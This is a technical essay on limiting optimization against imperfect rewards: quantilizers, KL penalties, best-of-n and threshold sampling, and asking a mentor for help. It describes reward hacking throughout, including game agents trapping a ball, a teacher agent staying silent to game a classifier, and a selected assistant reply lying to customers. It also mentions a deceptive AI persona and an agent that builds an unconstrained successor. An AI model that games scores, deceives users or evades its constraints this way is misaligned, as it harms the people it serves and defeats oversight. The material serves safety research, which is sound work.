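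His other suggestion is to arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring action certainly exists. For example, the system might be asked to make one paperclip, with no credit for any more and with equipment nearby for melting and stretching steel. People can be fairly confident that this equipment is enough, because they could make the paperclip themselves. If one safe plan works, many similar plans probably do too, so a randomly chosen good plan is likely to be safe. But this approach requires a task that people already understand well and a score with a known maximum.

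### When the score also misses benefits

So far the score has only ever been too generous. An action could also be better than its score, and Carey extends Taylor's analysis to cover this. In what he calls a robust reward problem, an action's true value is its score plus an unknown remainder. The system also has demonstrations by people, and the remainder averages at least −k over those demonstrations. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but should then show it by example. Carey looks for the strategy with the best worst case over every remainder that fits these facts. The answer depends on how large the remainder can be in each direction:

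| Possible remainders | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most b, with no lower limit | A quantilizer with a suitable q | Quantilizer's expected score − k/q − (1/q − 1)·b |
| At least −d, with no upper limit | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − d, or imitation's expected score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Imitation's expected score − k |

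Taylor's original theorem is the top row, with b = 0. The guarantee weakens quickly as b rises. An average remainder of −0.11 might come from a small loss on every action, or from a benefit on most actions that hides a much larger loss on a few. In the second case, a quantilizer might give up the benefit and keep the loss. In the customer example, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 6.92 if the score never underrates a reply. If the score can underrate one by up to 0.2 points, the guarantee falls to 5.12, which is worse than imitation's 5.19. Carey's result therefore favours quantilizing only if the designer can be sure that any unscored benefits are small.

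If losses are limited but benefits are not, a quantilizer guarantees less than one of the two extremes, maximizing or imitation. Suppose no reply can be more than 2 points worse than its score. The maximizer sends the reply that scores 10, which guarantees at least 8. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 6.02, because its replies have a lower expected score and could all be 2 points worse than their scores. If losses could reach 110, the maximizer would guarantee only −100, and imitation would be the better choice. The maximizer and imitation offer equal guarantees when the largest possible loss is about 4.8 points.

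If the remainder has no limit in either direction, no system that departs from imitation has a guarantee, not even a 0.99-quantilizer. Such a system must do one thing more often than people do and another less often. Suppose the first is disastrous and the second wonderful, and their effects cancel out at the rates at which people do them. The system then does worse than people, and if both effects are made larger, it can do arbitrarily worse.

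Taylor saw this problem in her own design. Ordinary human actions may have enormous long-term effects, because a trivial choice can change which people meet or which projects succeed. Suppose these effects include an average hidden harm of 1,000 and an average hidden benefit of 1,000, so that they cancel out under imitation. A 0.1-quantilizer could cause an average hidden harm of 10,000 with none of the benefit. The theorem would still hold, but a bound of ten times an enormous harm offers little reassurance. MIRI lists this as a weakness of the design, along with poor behaviour in repeated games, where the risks of separate decisions can compound. MIRI also mentions a variant that Taylor calls targeted-impact quantilization, in which the designer requires low impact only within a restricted domain.

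How much this matters depends on the job. When an AI system replies to a customer, most of the unscored effects probably reach only that customer, and an unpleasant surprise seems more likely than a wonderful one. A system that runs a company for years can do unscored good or harm in many more ways, so Carey's bottom row describes it better.

### Carey's experiments and later tests

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that a player could raise by cheating. To build the quantilizers, he ranked whole recordings of people playing each game by proxy reward, then trained small neural networks to imitate the top fraction.

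| Task | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | True objective | What the reward maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

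The maximizers were reinforcement learning agents that earned high proxy rewards but did poorly on the true objective. The quantilizers beat them in all three tasks, but beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

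The theory would suggest almost the reverse. Video Pinball was the only task where the remainder had an upper limit, since the best a player can do is never trap the ball. So it was the only task where a quantilizer had a guarantee. In Hopper the remainder had no limit in either direction, but people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so choosing recordings by lean happened to choose good ones.

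A shortage of data may partly explain the disappointing results. The top 1% of the recordings is 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not reliably produce a higher proxy reward, so the trained networks did not behave like ideal quantilizers.

Hopper departed from the theory in another way. The human players could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. The trained system used the average of its predicted pushes, which could be a partial push that no player had made. The base distribution gives such a movement a probability of zero, so Taylor's bound doesn't cover it. The best result in the study is therefore evidence that imitating selected demonstrations can work well, but it provides little evidence about whether the bound holds in practice.

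Much of the later work on quantilizers is theoretical. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) adapts the idea to sequences of decisions, and the topic page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The AI Safety Camp group planned to study variants of the algorithm but spent most of its time on the foundations of agency and on toy examples.

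In the closest recent experiments, reported in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in several environments where a proxy reward matched the true reward fairly well under an ordinary base policy. When the agents optimized the proxy freely, the match broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. Penalizing agents during training for straying from the situations and actions typical of the base policy prevented this and let the true reward rise. This supports the idea that staying near a trusted policy can preserve some of the gains from optimization, but the agents were not quantilizers and had no fixed cap on density ratios.

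*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the penalty as a χ² (chi-squared) penalty. The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the base distribution, where w is the density ratio, so a few very large ratios increase it sharply. It also limits how much selection can raise the expected hidden cost, to at most the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation of the cost under the base distribution. For the 0.1-quantilizer in the customer example, this bound allows a hidden cost of up to 10.5, while Taylor's allows only 1.1. Taylor's bound is tighter there because the harm is rare and severe. If every action had nearly the same hidden cost, the χ² bound would be tighter.

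## Does the guarantee survive when the human distribution is learned?

Taylor's bound still holds when the base distribution comes from a model trained to imitate people, but it protects against less. Write h(a) for the probability that a person takes action a, and m(a) for the model's estimate of it. A quantilizer built on the model satisfies

expected hidden cost after selection ≤ (1/q) × Σ m(a)·c(a), summed over all actions,

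and h doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.0001 to acts that no person would take, and these acts get the highest scores. A 0.01-quantilizer then takes one of them 1% of the time.

In the customer example, suppose the learned model adds a fourth kind of reply, which promises the customer a million-pound refund. No employee would send it, but the model gives it a probability of 0.0001, taken from the ordinary replies. This reply has an approval score of 12 and a true value of −10,000.

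| Rule | Expected hidden cost, exact human distribution | Expected hidden cost, learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.10 | 11.1 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 11.0 | 111 |

The model's error makes the result in every row about ten times worse. A designer who measured the hidden cost of real employees' replies and divided it by q would expect the figures in the middle column but get those in the right-hand column.

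Ordinary training does little to remove such an error. It usually rewards the model for giving high probability to what people did, and putting a total probability of 0.0001 on impossible replies lowers that reward by only 0.0001 nats per decision. Random audits can easily miss the lies and are even less likely to catch refund promises. An auditor would need to check about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a refund promise.

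The bound can be restored if the model's maximum error is known. If the model never overstates the probability of any set of actions by more than δ, a quantilizer causes a given disaster with probability at most (the person's probability + δ) / q. This is useful only if δ is much smaller than q, which is hard to achieve for a model that writes long replies. If the model has a 0.0001 chance at each word of making a slip no person would make, about 5% of its 500-word replies contain one. A 0.01-quantilizer could then choose only replies with slips if the evaluator scored them highest.

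### When the predictor is too good

A very accurate model creates a different problem, because it might predict the person's action with near certainty and leave nothing to select from. A less accurate model offers more variety, but that variety reflects the model's errors more than the person's behavior. A reader once raised this problem with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah.

Suppose the model puts 99.9% on one action and 0.1% on everything else. A 0.1-quantilizer still takes the predicted action at least 99% of the time. Taking the alternatives half the time would require a q of 0.002, and the quantilizer would then be choosing from the part of the distribution where the model's mistakes are hardest to tell from real human possibilities. The person could help by acting unpredictably on purpose, but it is unclear how they should do that.

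Shah said he had no great answer. He noted that people often fail to take a plan because it never occurred to them, not because they considered and rejected it. He therefore suggested predicting what the person would do from many slightly different starting points. For example, the options could be listed in a different order, the room could be a little warmer or colder, or the person could have just thought of some random words. Any of these changes can backfire, as changing the temperature would if the person were deciding whether to wear a jacket. Shah expected the variations to be fine in most cases, perhaps with different ones for different domains.

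This could produce real human variety. But the bound would depend on the average harm across the imagined situations, and there may be no record of what the person did in any of them.

The dilemma is less severe for text written by many people. Even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many continuations, because any of those people could be the writer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using this spread by prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. But the prompt also fits someone who wrongly thinks of themselves as good. Asking for an extremely capable person, or selecting more strongly among the answers, makes the chosen text more likely to come from a non-human character, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter on the post thought selection was a minor danger compared with training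 text that was unsafe to begin with.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence from an imitator. Developers of language models use a similar penalty, hoping that a system that stays close to the imitator will also stay close to the people the imitator learned from.

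A case with two possible outcomes shows why this can fail. A trusted person never presses a certain button. The imitator presses it with probability 0.0001, and the trained system copies the imitator exactly. The three divergences are:

- from the system to the imitator, KL(system ‖ imitator) = 0;
- from the person to the imitator, KL(person ‖ imitator) = −ln(0.9999), or about 0.0001;
- from the system to the person, KL(system ‖ person) = infinity.

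KL divergence averages over the actions of the first of the two policies it compares. Training an imitator reduces the divergence from person to imitator, which therefore gives almost no weight to actions the person never takes. Safety depends on the divergence from system to person, which can be arbitrarily large even when the divergences from person to imitator and from system to imitator are both small.

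This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation probably won't cause human extinction. A one-in-a-billion chance of an inhuman act matters little if the system only samples from the imitator, but much more if an optimizer is searching for that act.

### Why novelty weakens the limit

The main theorem in the 2024 paper concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every predictor that a computer program could implement. A predictor whose program is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler predictors start with more. Each predictor then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data.

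Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the history so far, and suppose it has just happened for the first time. Then for any reward target v below the maximum achievable, some policy beats the target while its KL divergence from the imitator is at most

K(E) + K(U) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward. In the third term, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and a program needs the product v·ξ to know when its search has found a good enough policy. The constant d covers the code for the search itself. Call the total Δ. The proof works as follows:

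1. Take any predictor of the person's behaviour. Build a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that the person will start pursuing reward.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
3. Before E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
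4. When E happens, predictors of the second kind therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least that share of its probability.

If Δ were 20, the share would be about one in a million. The result holds even if the people in the data would never behave that way, because none of the data comes from after E.

More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The clock alone is enough to show this, because "It is now step one billion" is an event,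 and however long the system has run, a much larger number with a very short description still lies ahead. As a more practical parallel, they cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

An agent may also have a KL limit that covers its whole lifetime. Imitating people adds no KL divergence, so the agent can imitate them until something new happens and then use the whole limit to pursue reward.

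Other measures of closeness can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. The paper proves that if a designer limits this distance instead, only the actions that maximize reward gain probability, even if the system has a perfect model of the person. A finite KL divergence at least keeps the system from doing anything to which the imitator gives zero probability.

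Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, which the paper describes as the main limitation of its negative results. The size of Δ also matters. A program that searches over policies could easily take thousands of bits, and 2^−1000 is negligible for most purposes. But a per-token budget grows with the length of the output. At 0.1 nats per token, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has a total budget of 1,000 nats, or over 1,400 bits.

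### The teacher who says nothing

To test whether a real language model leaves the same kind of opening, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was a small classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the agent.

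The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. A small penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept it from learning anything. They therefore built the budget into the agent's network. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Short empty turns also fit many rewards into one conversation, and the 20-nat agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat agents could not force silence as reliably, but they used most of their KL budget trying. For both, most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because after several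 empty lines Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost none.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and the agent with more freedom to optimize usually lost:

| Comparison | Larger-budget agent judged better | Larger-budget agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
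| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the conversation's length but kept the total budget the same, silence became no rarer for the 10-nat agents and more common for the 20-nat ones, even though the average divergence per token had halved. They conclude that developers should track total divergence.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to making something e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents are further from people than from the model of people, as the theory predicts. But they are guessing about the data. Mixtral was presumably trained on web pages as well as conversations, and some of those pages may be worksheets or broken transcripts with blank lines after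 a speaker's name. In that case, the silence might accurately imitate documents that people wrote.

The experiment also does not test one step of the theory. In the theorem, the inhuman policy is simple because a short program can define it as the one that maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The results do show that an optimizer can push a good language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern with little KL divergence.

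### What carries over to sampling and selection

The part of the argument about the imitator applies directly to best-of-n and quantilizers. In a new situation, an imitator has to assign some probability to acts that people would never take, whatever happens to its proposals afterwards. Selection will then favour those acts if they score well, which they may well do, since the evaluator has probably seen few examples of them either.

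A limit on KL divergence allows far more amplification of rare acts than a quantilizer does. Suppose the imitator gives a reward-seeking policy a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. A system that followed this policy 10% of the time and imitated otherwise would have a KL divergence of at most 2 bits from the imitator. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 also has a divergence of 2 bits, but it can make the policy at most four times as likely, or about four in a million. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when a system makes a very rare act enormously more likely, as long as the system doesn't take the act too often. Quantilizers and best-of-n limit how many times more likely each act can become.

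The silent teacher is a similar case. If one Mixtral conversation in 22,000 were silent throughout, a best-of-100 sampler would draw a silent one in less than 0.5% of batches. Reinforcement learning reached silence over millions of training steps by building on what had worked before, whereas a sampler starts again with each batch and can select only from what it draws.

A quantilizer also gains nothing by waiting for an unprecedented event, since it has no budget to save. But its cap applies separately to each decision, so the overall limit weakens over a long series of decisions. Selection can also distort later proposals. If a sampler picks an empty reply, the model generates its next proposals as continuations of a conversation that already contains one.

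All of this assumes that the proposer is an imitator, not a model that reinforcement learning has already pushed towards strategies like the silent teacher's.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy in the 2024 paper is to use a different imitator, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It considers many models of the person and updates their weights as it sees what the person does. At each decision, it goes through three steps:

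1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose two models of a customer service employee remain plausible. One assigns 90% probability to ordinary replies, 10% to excellent replies and 0% to refund promises. The other assigns 88%, 11% and 1%. Averaging the two with equal weight would give refund promises a probability of 0.5%. The cautious imitator sends an ordinary reply 88% of the time, sends an excellent one 10% of the time and asks for help the other 2%. It never promises a refund, because one plausible model assigns that zero probability.

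The true model of the person stays among the models kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a policy's KL divergence from the person is no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

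The same inequality restores Taylor's original bound for the quantilizer. If selection gives each action at most 1/q times its minimum probability, that is also at most 1/q times the person's probability. In the example, a 0.1-quantilizer would send an excellent reply every time. If the minimums add up to less than q, these limits add up to less than 1, and the system has to use the remaining probability to ask for help.

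An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes stays finite however long the imitator runs. They also simulated a travel agency assistant that chooses restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee it was learning from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps.

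The simulation went far better than the theory guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee that the true model stays on the list, which is the one a quantilizer needs, is much stronger. Its chance of failure is at most about five in a billion.

Both guarantees assume that one of the candidate models describes the person exactly, which was true by design in the simulation. No one knows how to write a list of candidates that meets this condition for a real person, or how to estimate w to set α. The exact method also takes too much computation to run, so neither paper tests it on a language model. A developer might train several imitators and take the minimum over those, but imitators trained on the same text could share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues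 are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

Long answers are also a problem, because small chances of needing help add up. If disagreement between the models leads to a request for help with 1% probability at each token, the system finishes a 500-token reply without help only about once in 150 attempts.

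### Mentors and consensus

Later work also lets the system ask for help but changes when it asks. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that can make mistakes it can't undo. It can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They prove that its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than its running time, so it asks for help less and less often.

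*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement to stay close to a person. The agent maximizes reward almost all the time. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could fall as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

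They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent will never bring about the event E before a mentor has. The same kind of event that weakened the KL limit now makes the agent ask for help. The simplest events are the easiest to guard against, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids beneficial results that no mentor could achieve. It might also build a successor that lacks its constraints. The work is theoretical, and the agent as defined is not computable.

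*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers can already run. It uses several models, at least s of which are safe, though nobody needs to know which. The sampler picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of the probabilities from all the models. After R rejections, it declines to answer. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance of one from the s safest models. With s = 1, accepted answers appear in proportion to the lowest probability that any model gives them, which is the rule the cautious imitator uses.

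In one test, two of three image sources were ordinary and the third hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give a harmful image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no harmful images over 30 prompts, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of harmful images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so assigned each image the same probability.

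Separately developed language models agree much less. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, in which case the sampler would almost always decline. They expect more agreement on tightly constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

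## Is it safer to accept a good enough proposal or to take the best one?

For the same average number of draws, accepting the first good enough proposal can gain more than taking the best of a batch, with almost exactly the same harm. Whether it does depends on where the designer sets the threshold, and both rules become dangerous when selection is strong. Both need only samples and scores, so they work with any current language model.

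### Taking the best of n

Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than action a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions tie, best-of-n picks a with probability

π(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n.

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws scores higher than a. The second removes the cases in which every draw scores lower than a. If several actions tie, the formula gives their combined probability.

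Best-of-n can pick a candidate a only if a is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·π₀(a), so no density ratio can exceed n. The chosen candidate's hidden cost is at most the total for all n draws, so its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of imitation. Best-of-n therefore has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q.

The KL divergence takes one more step. When every individual action is unlikely, the density ratio is close to n·F^(n−1), and its average logarithm is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln F. After selection, ln F averages −1/n, which gives

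KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Papers on language models had treated the formula as exact since at least 2020. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n gives the worse answer with probability 1/2^n, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing.

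The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues point out that a 2022 derivation by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao relied on this assumption without stating it. The assumption usually holds for long replies, but for a question such as "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already quite inaccurate at n = 20. Published comparisons therefore overstated how far best-of-n had drifted from the base model, which made it look worse than it is.

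### Taking the first that passes

Suppose each draw passes the bar with probability p. Threshold acceptance returns a passing action a on its first draw with probability π₀(a), on its second with probability (1−p)·π₀(a), on its third with probability (1−p)²·π₀(a), and so on. The sum is

π(a) = π₀(a) / p,

and actions below the bar have probability zero. Every action that passes has a density ratio of exactly 1/p, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). The average number of draws is also 1/p, though it varies a lot. With a pass rate of 10%, the average is 10, but about one run in eight needs more than 20.

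This is the quantilizer's formula with p in place of q. If the designer sets the threshold so that the top tenth of the base distribution passes, threshold acceptance is a 0.1-quantilizer, and it never has to list or rank all the possible actions. When actions tie at the threshold, the rule may have to accept only a random fraction of them. In the customer example, a 0.01-quantilizer accepts every lie it draws and accepts each excellent reply with probability 1/11.

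Which rule looks better depends on what the designer holds fixed. Beirami and colleagues measure success by the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer outscores an ordinary draw. Without ties, their formulas give:

| Rule | Average draws | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Threshold, 10% pass | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
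| Threshold, 24.6% pass | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |

The threshold wins more often than best-of-n for a given number of draws, but less often for a given KL divergence. KL divergence matters most to a developer who wants to preserve the model's general abilities. The density ratio matters more for rare disasters. At a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, best-of-n can make a disaster ten times as likely, compared with only about four times for the threshold.

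### The customer example under both rules

Under best-of-n, the assistant sends an ordinary reply with probability 0.9^n, because all n draws must be ordinary. It sends a lie with probability 1 − 0.999^n, because one lie in the batch is enough. Otherwise it sends an excellent reply.

| Rule | Average draws | Ordinary | Excellent | Lies | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 5.19 |
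| Best-of-10 | 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 5.88 |
| 0.1-quantilizer (bar at 8) | 10 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 6.92 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% | −2.28 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 0% | 90% | 10% | −2.80 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | −60.3 |
| 0.001-quantilizer (bar at 10) | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −100 |

Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer both cap the density ratio at 10, and both make lies ten times likelier, or nearly. The quantilizer also makes excellent replies ten times likelier, but best-of-10 makes them only 6.5 times likelier, because in about a third of batches all ten draws are ordinary and it has to send one of them. Best-of-10 therefore does practically the same harm for less benefit, as Taylor's optimality theorem would suggest.

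In this example, 5.88 is the highest value that best-of-n reaches for any n. From n = 25 onwards, it does worse than imitation.

Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 0.89 nats here, below the formula's 1.40 because so many replies tie. A quantilizer with q = 0.153 has the same divergence. Best-of-10 has a slightly higher expected score (6.974 against 6.968) but a lower true value (5.88 against 6.25), because it chooses more often from the top-scoring replies, where the lies are.

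Best-of-n does slightly better than the quantilizer at 100 draws and much better at 1,000, but only because some batches happen to contain no lie. Neither rule is safe with that many draws. As n grows or the pass rate shrinks, both end up choosing only the highest-scoring actions, whatever those are. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for best-of-n with an imperfect score and a large n.

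### Where to put the bar

Best-of-n needs only a ranking of the candidates, but a fixed bar also needs scores that are comparable across prompts. Reward models don't ensure this, because they learn only how answers to the same prompt compare. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, found that the median score varied widely across 100 prompts, even with the same language model and reward model, so nearly every candidate might clear a bar of 8 on one prompt and none on another.

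Even with well-calibrated scores, a fixed bar applies more selection pressure to harder prompts. It is very useful in practice because it stops early when good answers are common and keeps trying when they are rare. But if half of all draws pass on an easy prompt and one in 10,000 passes on a hard one, the cap on the density ratio rises from 2 to 10,000. Suppose a customer asks about a product with a serious fault, and no honest reply scores above 5. With the bar at 8, the assistant rejects about a thousand drafts on average before it sends a dishonest one that passes.

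Kalayci and colleagues set a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the estimated 99th percentile of its scores. A fixed percentile keeps the selection pressure constant, as a quantilizer does. But the top 1% of answers to a hard prompt may still be bad, and their percentile wouldn't show it.

Their method comes from a classic puzzle called Pandora's box, in which a person pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize found. The economist Martin Weitzman solved it in the 1970s. If each draw costs c and the distribution of scores is known, the best policy is to stop at the first score of at least τ, where τ satisfies

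average of max(score − τ, 0) = c.

At that level, the average gain from one more draw is just enough to justify the effort of making it. So the best policy for getting high scores with little effort is a form of threshold acceptance.

The same calculation can set a bar for safety. If imitation does at most k of hidden harm on average, a q-quantilizer guarantees at least its expected score minus k/q. Accepting the first proposal that clears the same bar takes 1/q draws on average, so the designer can account for the harm by subtracting k from the score for each draw. In the customer example k is 0.11, and the bar should be 8. If the assistant has an ordinary reply, it should draw again, because another draw would raise the score by 0.302 on average, which is more than k. If it has an excellent reply, it should stop, because another draw would add only 0.002.

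In practice nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance. Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the draws so far, and stop when the best draw is good enough given the uncertainty. They tested this on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For demanding targets, the method matched best-of-n's scores with 15–35% fewer draws, and saved the most when the target was strictest. But they didn't check whether the answers were better by any independent standard.

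Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that threshold acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. They also tested both methods on mathematics problems with known answers, using a small Qwen model to write the answers and other Qwen models to score them. Threshold acceptance was more accurate when there were few draws, and best-of-n caught up when there were many.

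The proof's condition doesn't hold when a persuasive lie ranks highest. In the customer example, threshold acceptance still beats best-of-n at 10 draws, but the proof doesn't guarantee this result.

Dorner and colleagues suggest two reasons why developers seldom use thresholds when answering users. A threshold controls the number of draws only indirectly, so it is hard to predict how much computation a query will need. The draws also come one after another, whereas a best-of-n system can generate all its candidates at once. Threshold acceptance is much more common in producing training data, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

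### When nothing passes

A limit on the number of draws keeps a fixed bar from searching until it finds something terrible. In their tests on full sets of problems, Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws and returned an empty answer, which they counted as wrong. With the same limit, the assistant with the faulty product would find a lie only 2.5% of the time. The designer then has to decide what it does in the other 97.5% of cases:

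- **Abstain.** The assistant sends nothing. But every reply it does send on this prompt is a lie, and a customer who keeps pressing "try again" will eventually get one.
- **Send the best of the 25.** The customer gets an ordinary honest reply.
- **Send a fresh draw without checking its score.** This is also nearly always an ordinary reply, and lies rise only from 2.5% to 2.6%.
- **Ask the overseer.** A person can write an honest reply that the proposer would rarely suggest, but has to do so for almost every question about the faulty product.

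Under each option, the assistant either sends a reply chosen from at most 26 draws or hands over to a person, so no proposal becomes more than 26 times as likely as in a single draw. Abstaining makes sense when a mediocre answer could do harm, such as one about a medical dose. For the faulty product, an ordinary reply seems better than no reply.

None of these options catches the lies that pass. The number of draws gives some warning, because a reply that passes after hundreds of failures probably comes from a rare part of the distribution. Beirami and colleagues show that if a reply passes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. A pass on the fourth draw gives 1.8 nats, and one on the 900th gives 7.4. A single estimate is noisy, but a designer could send the overseer any reply that took unusually many draws to find.

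In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) deliberately accept some failing draws. They limit the average density ratio of the answers the system gives, and show that plain threshold acceptance breaks any limit below 1/p, where p is the pass rate. If the pass rate is 10% and the limit is 5, their method accepts every draw that passes and one in 21 of those that fail. About 70% of the answers then pass the bar, and the system needs seven draws on average instead of ten. In the customer example this gives a true value of 6.34, between best-of-10's 5.88 and the full quantilizer's 6.92, and only 0.7% of the answers are lies. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from their analysis and experiments that methods of this type suit tight limits on drift and that best-of-n suits loose ones.

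### Filtering for safety, then taking the top score

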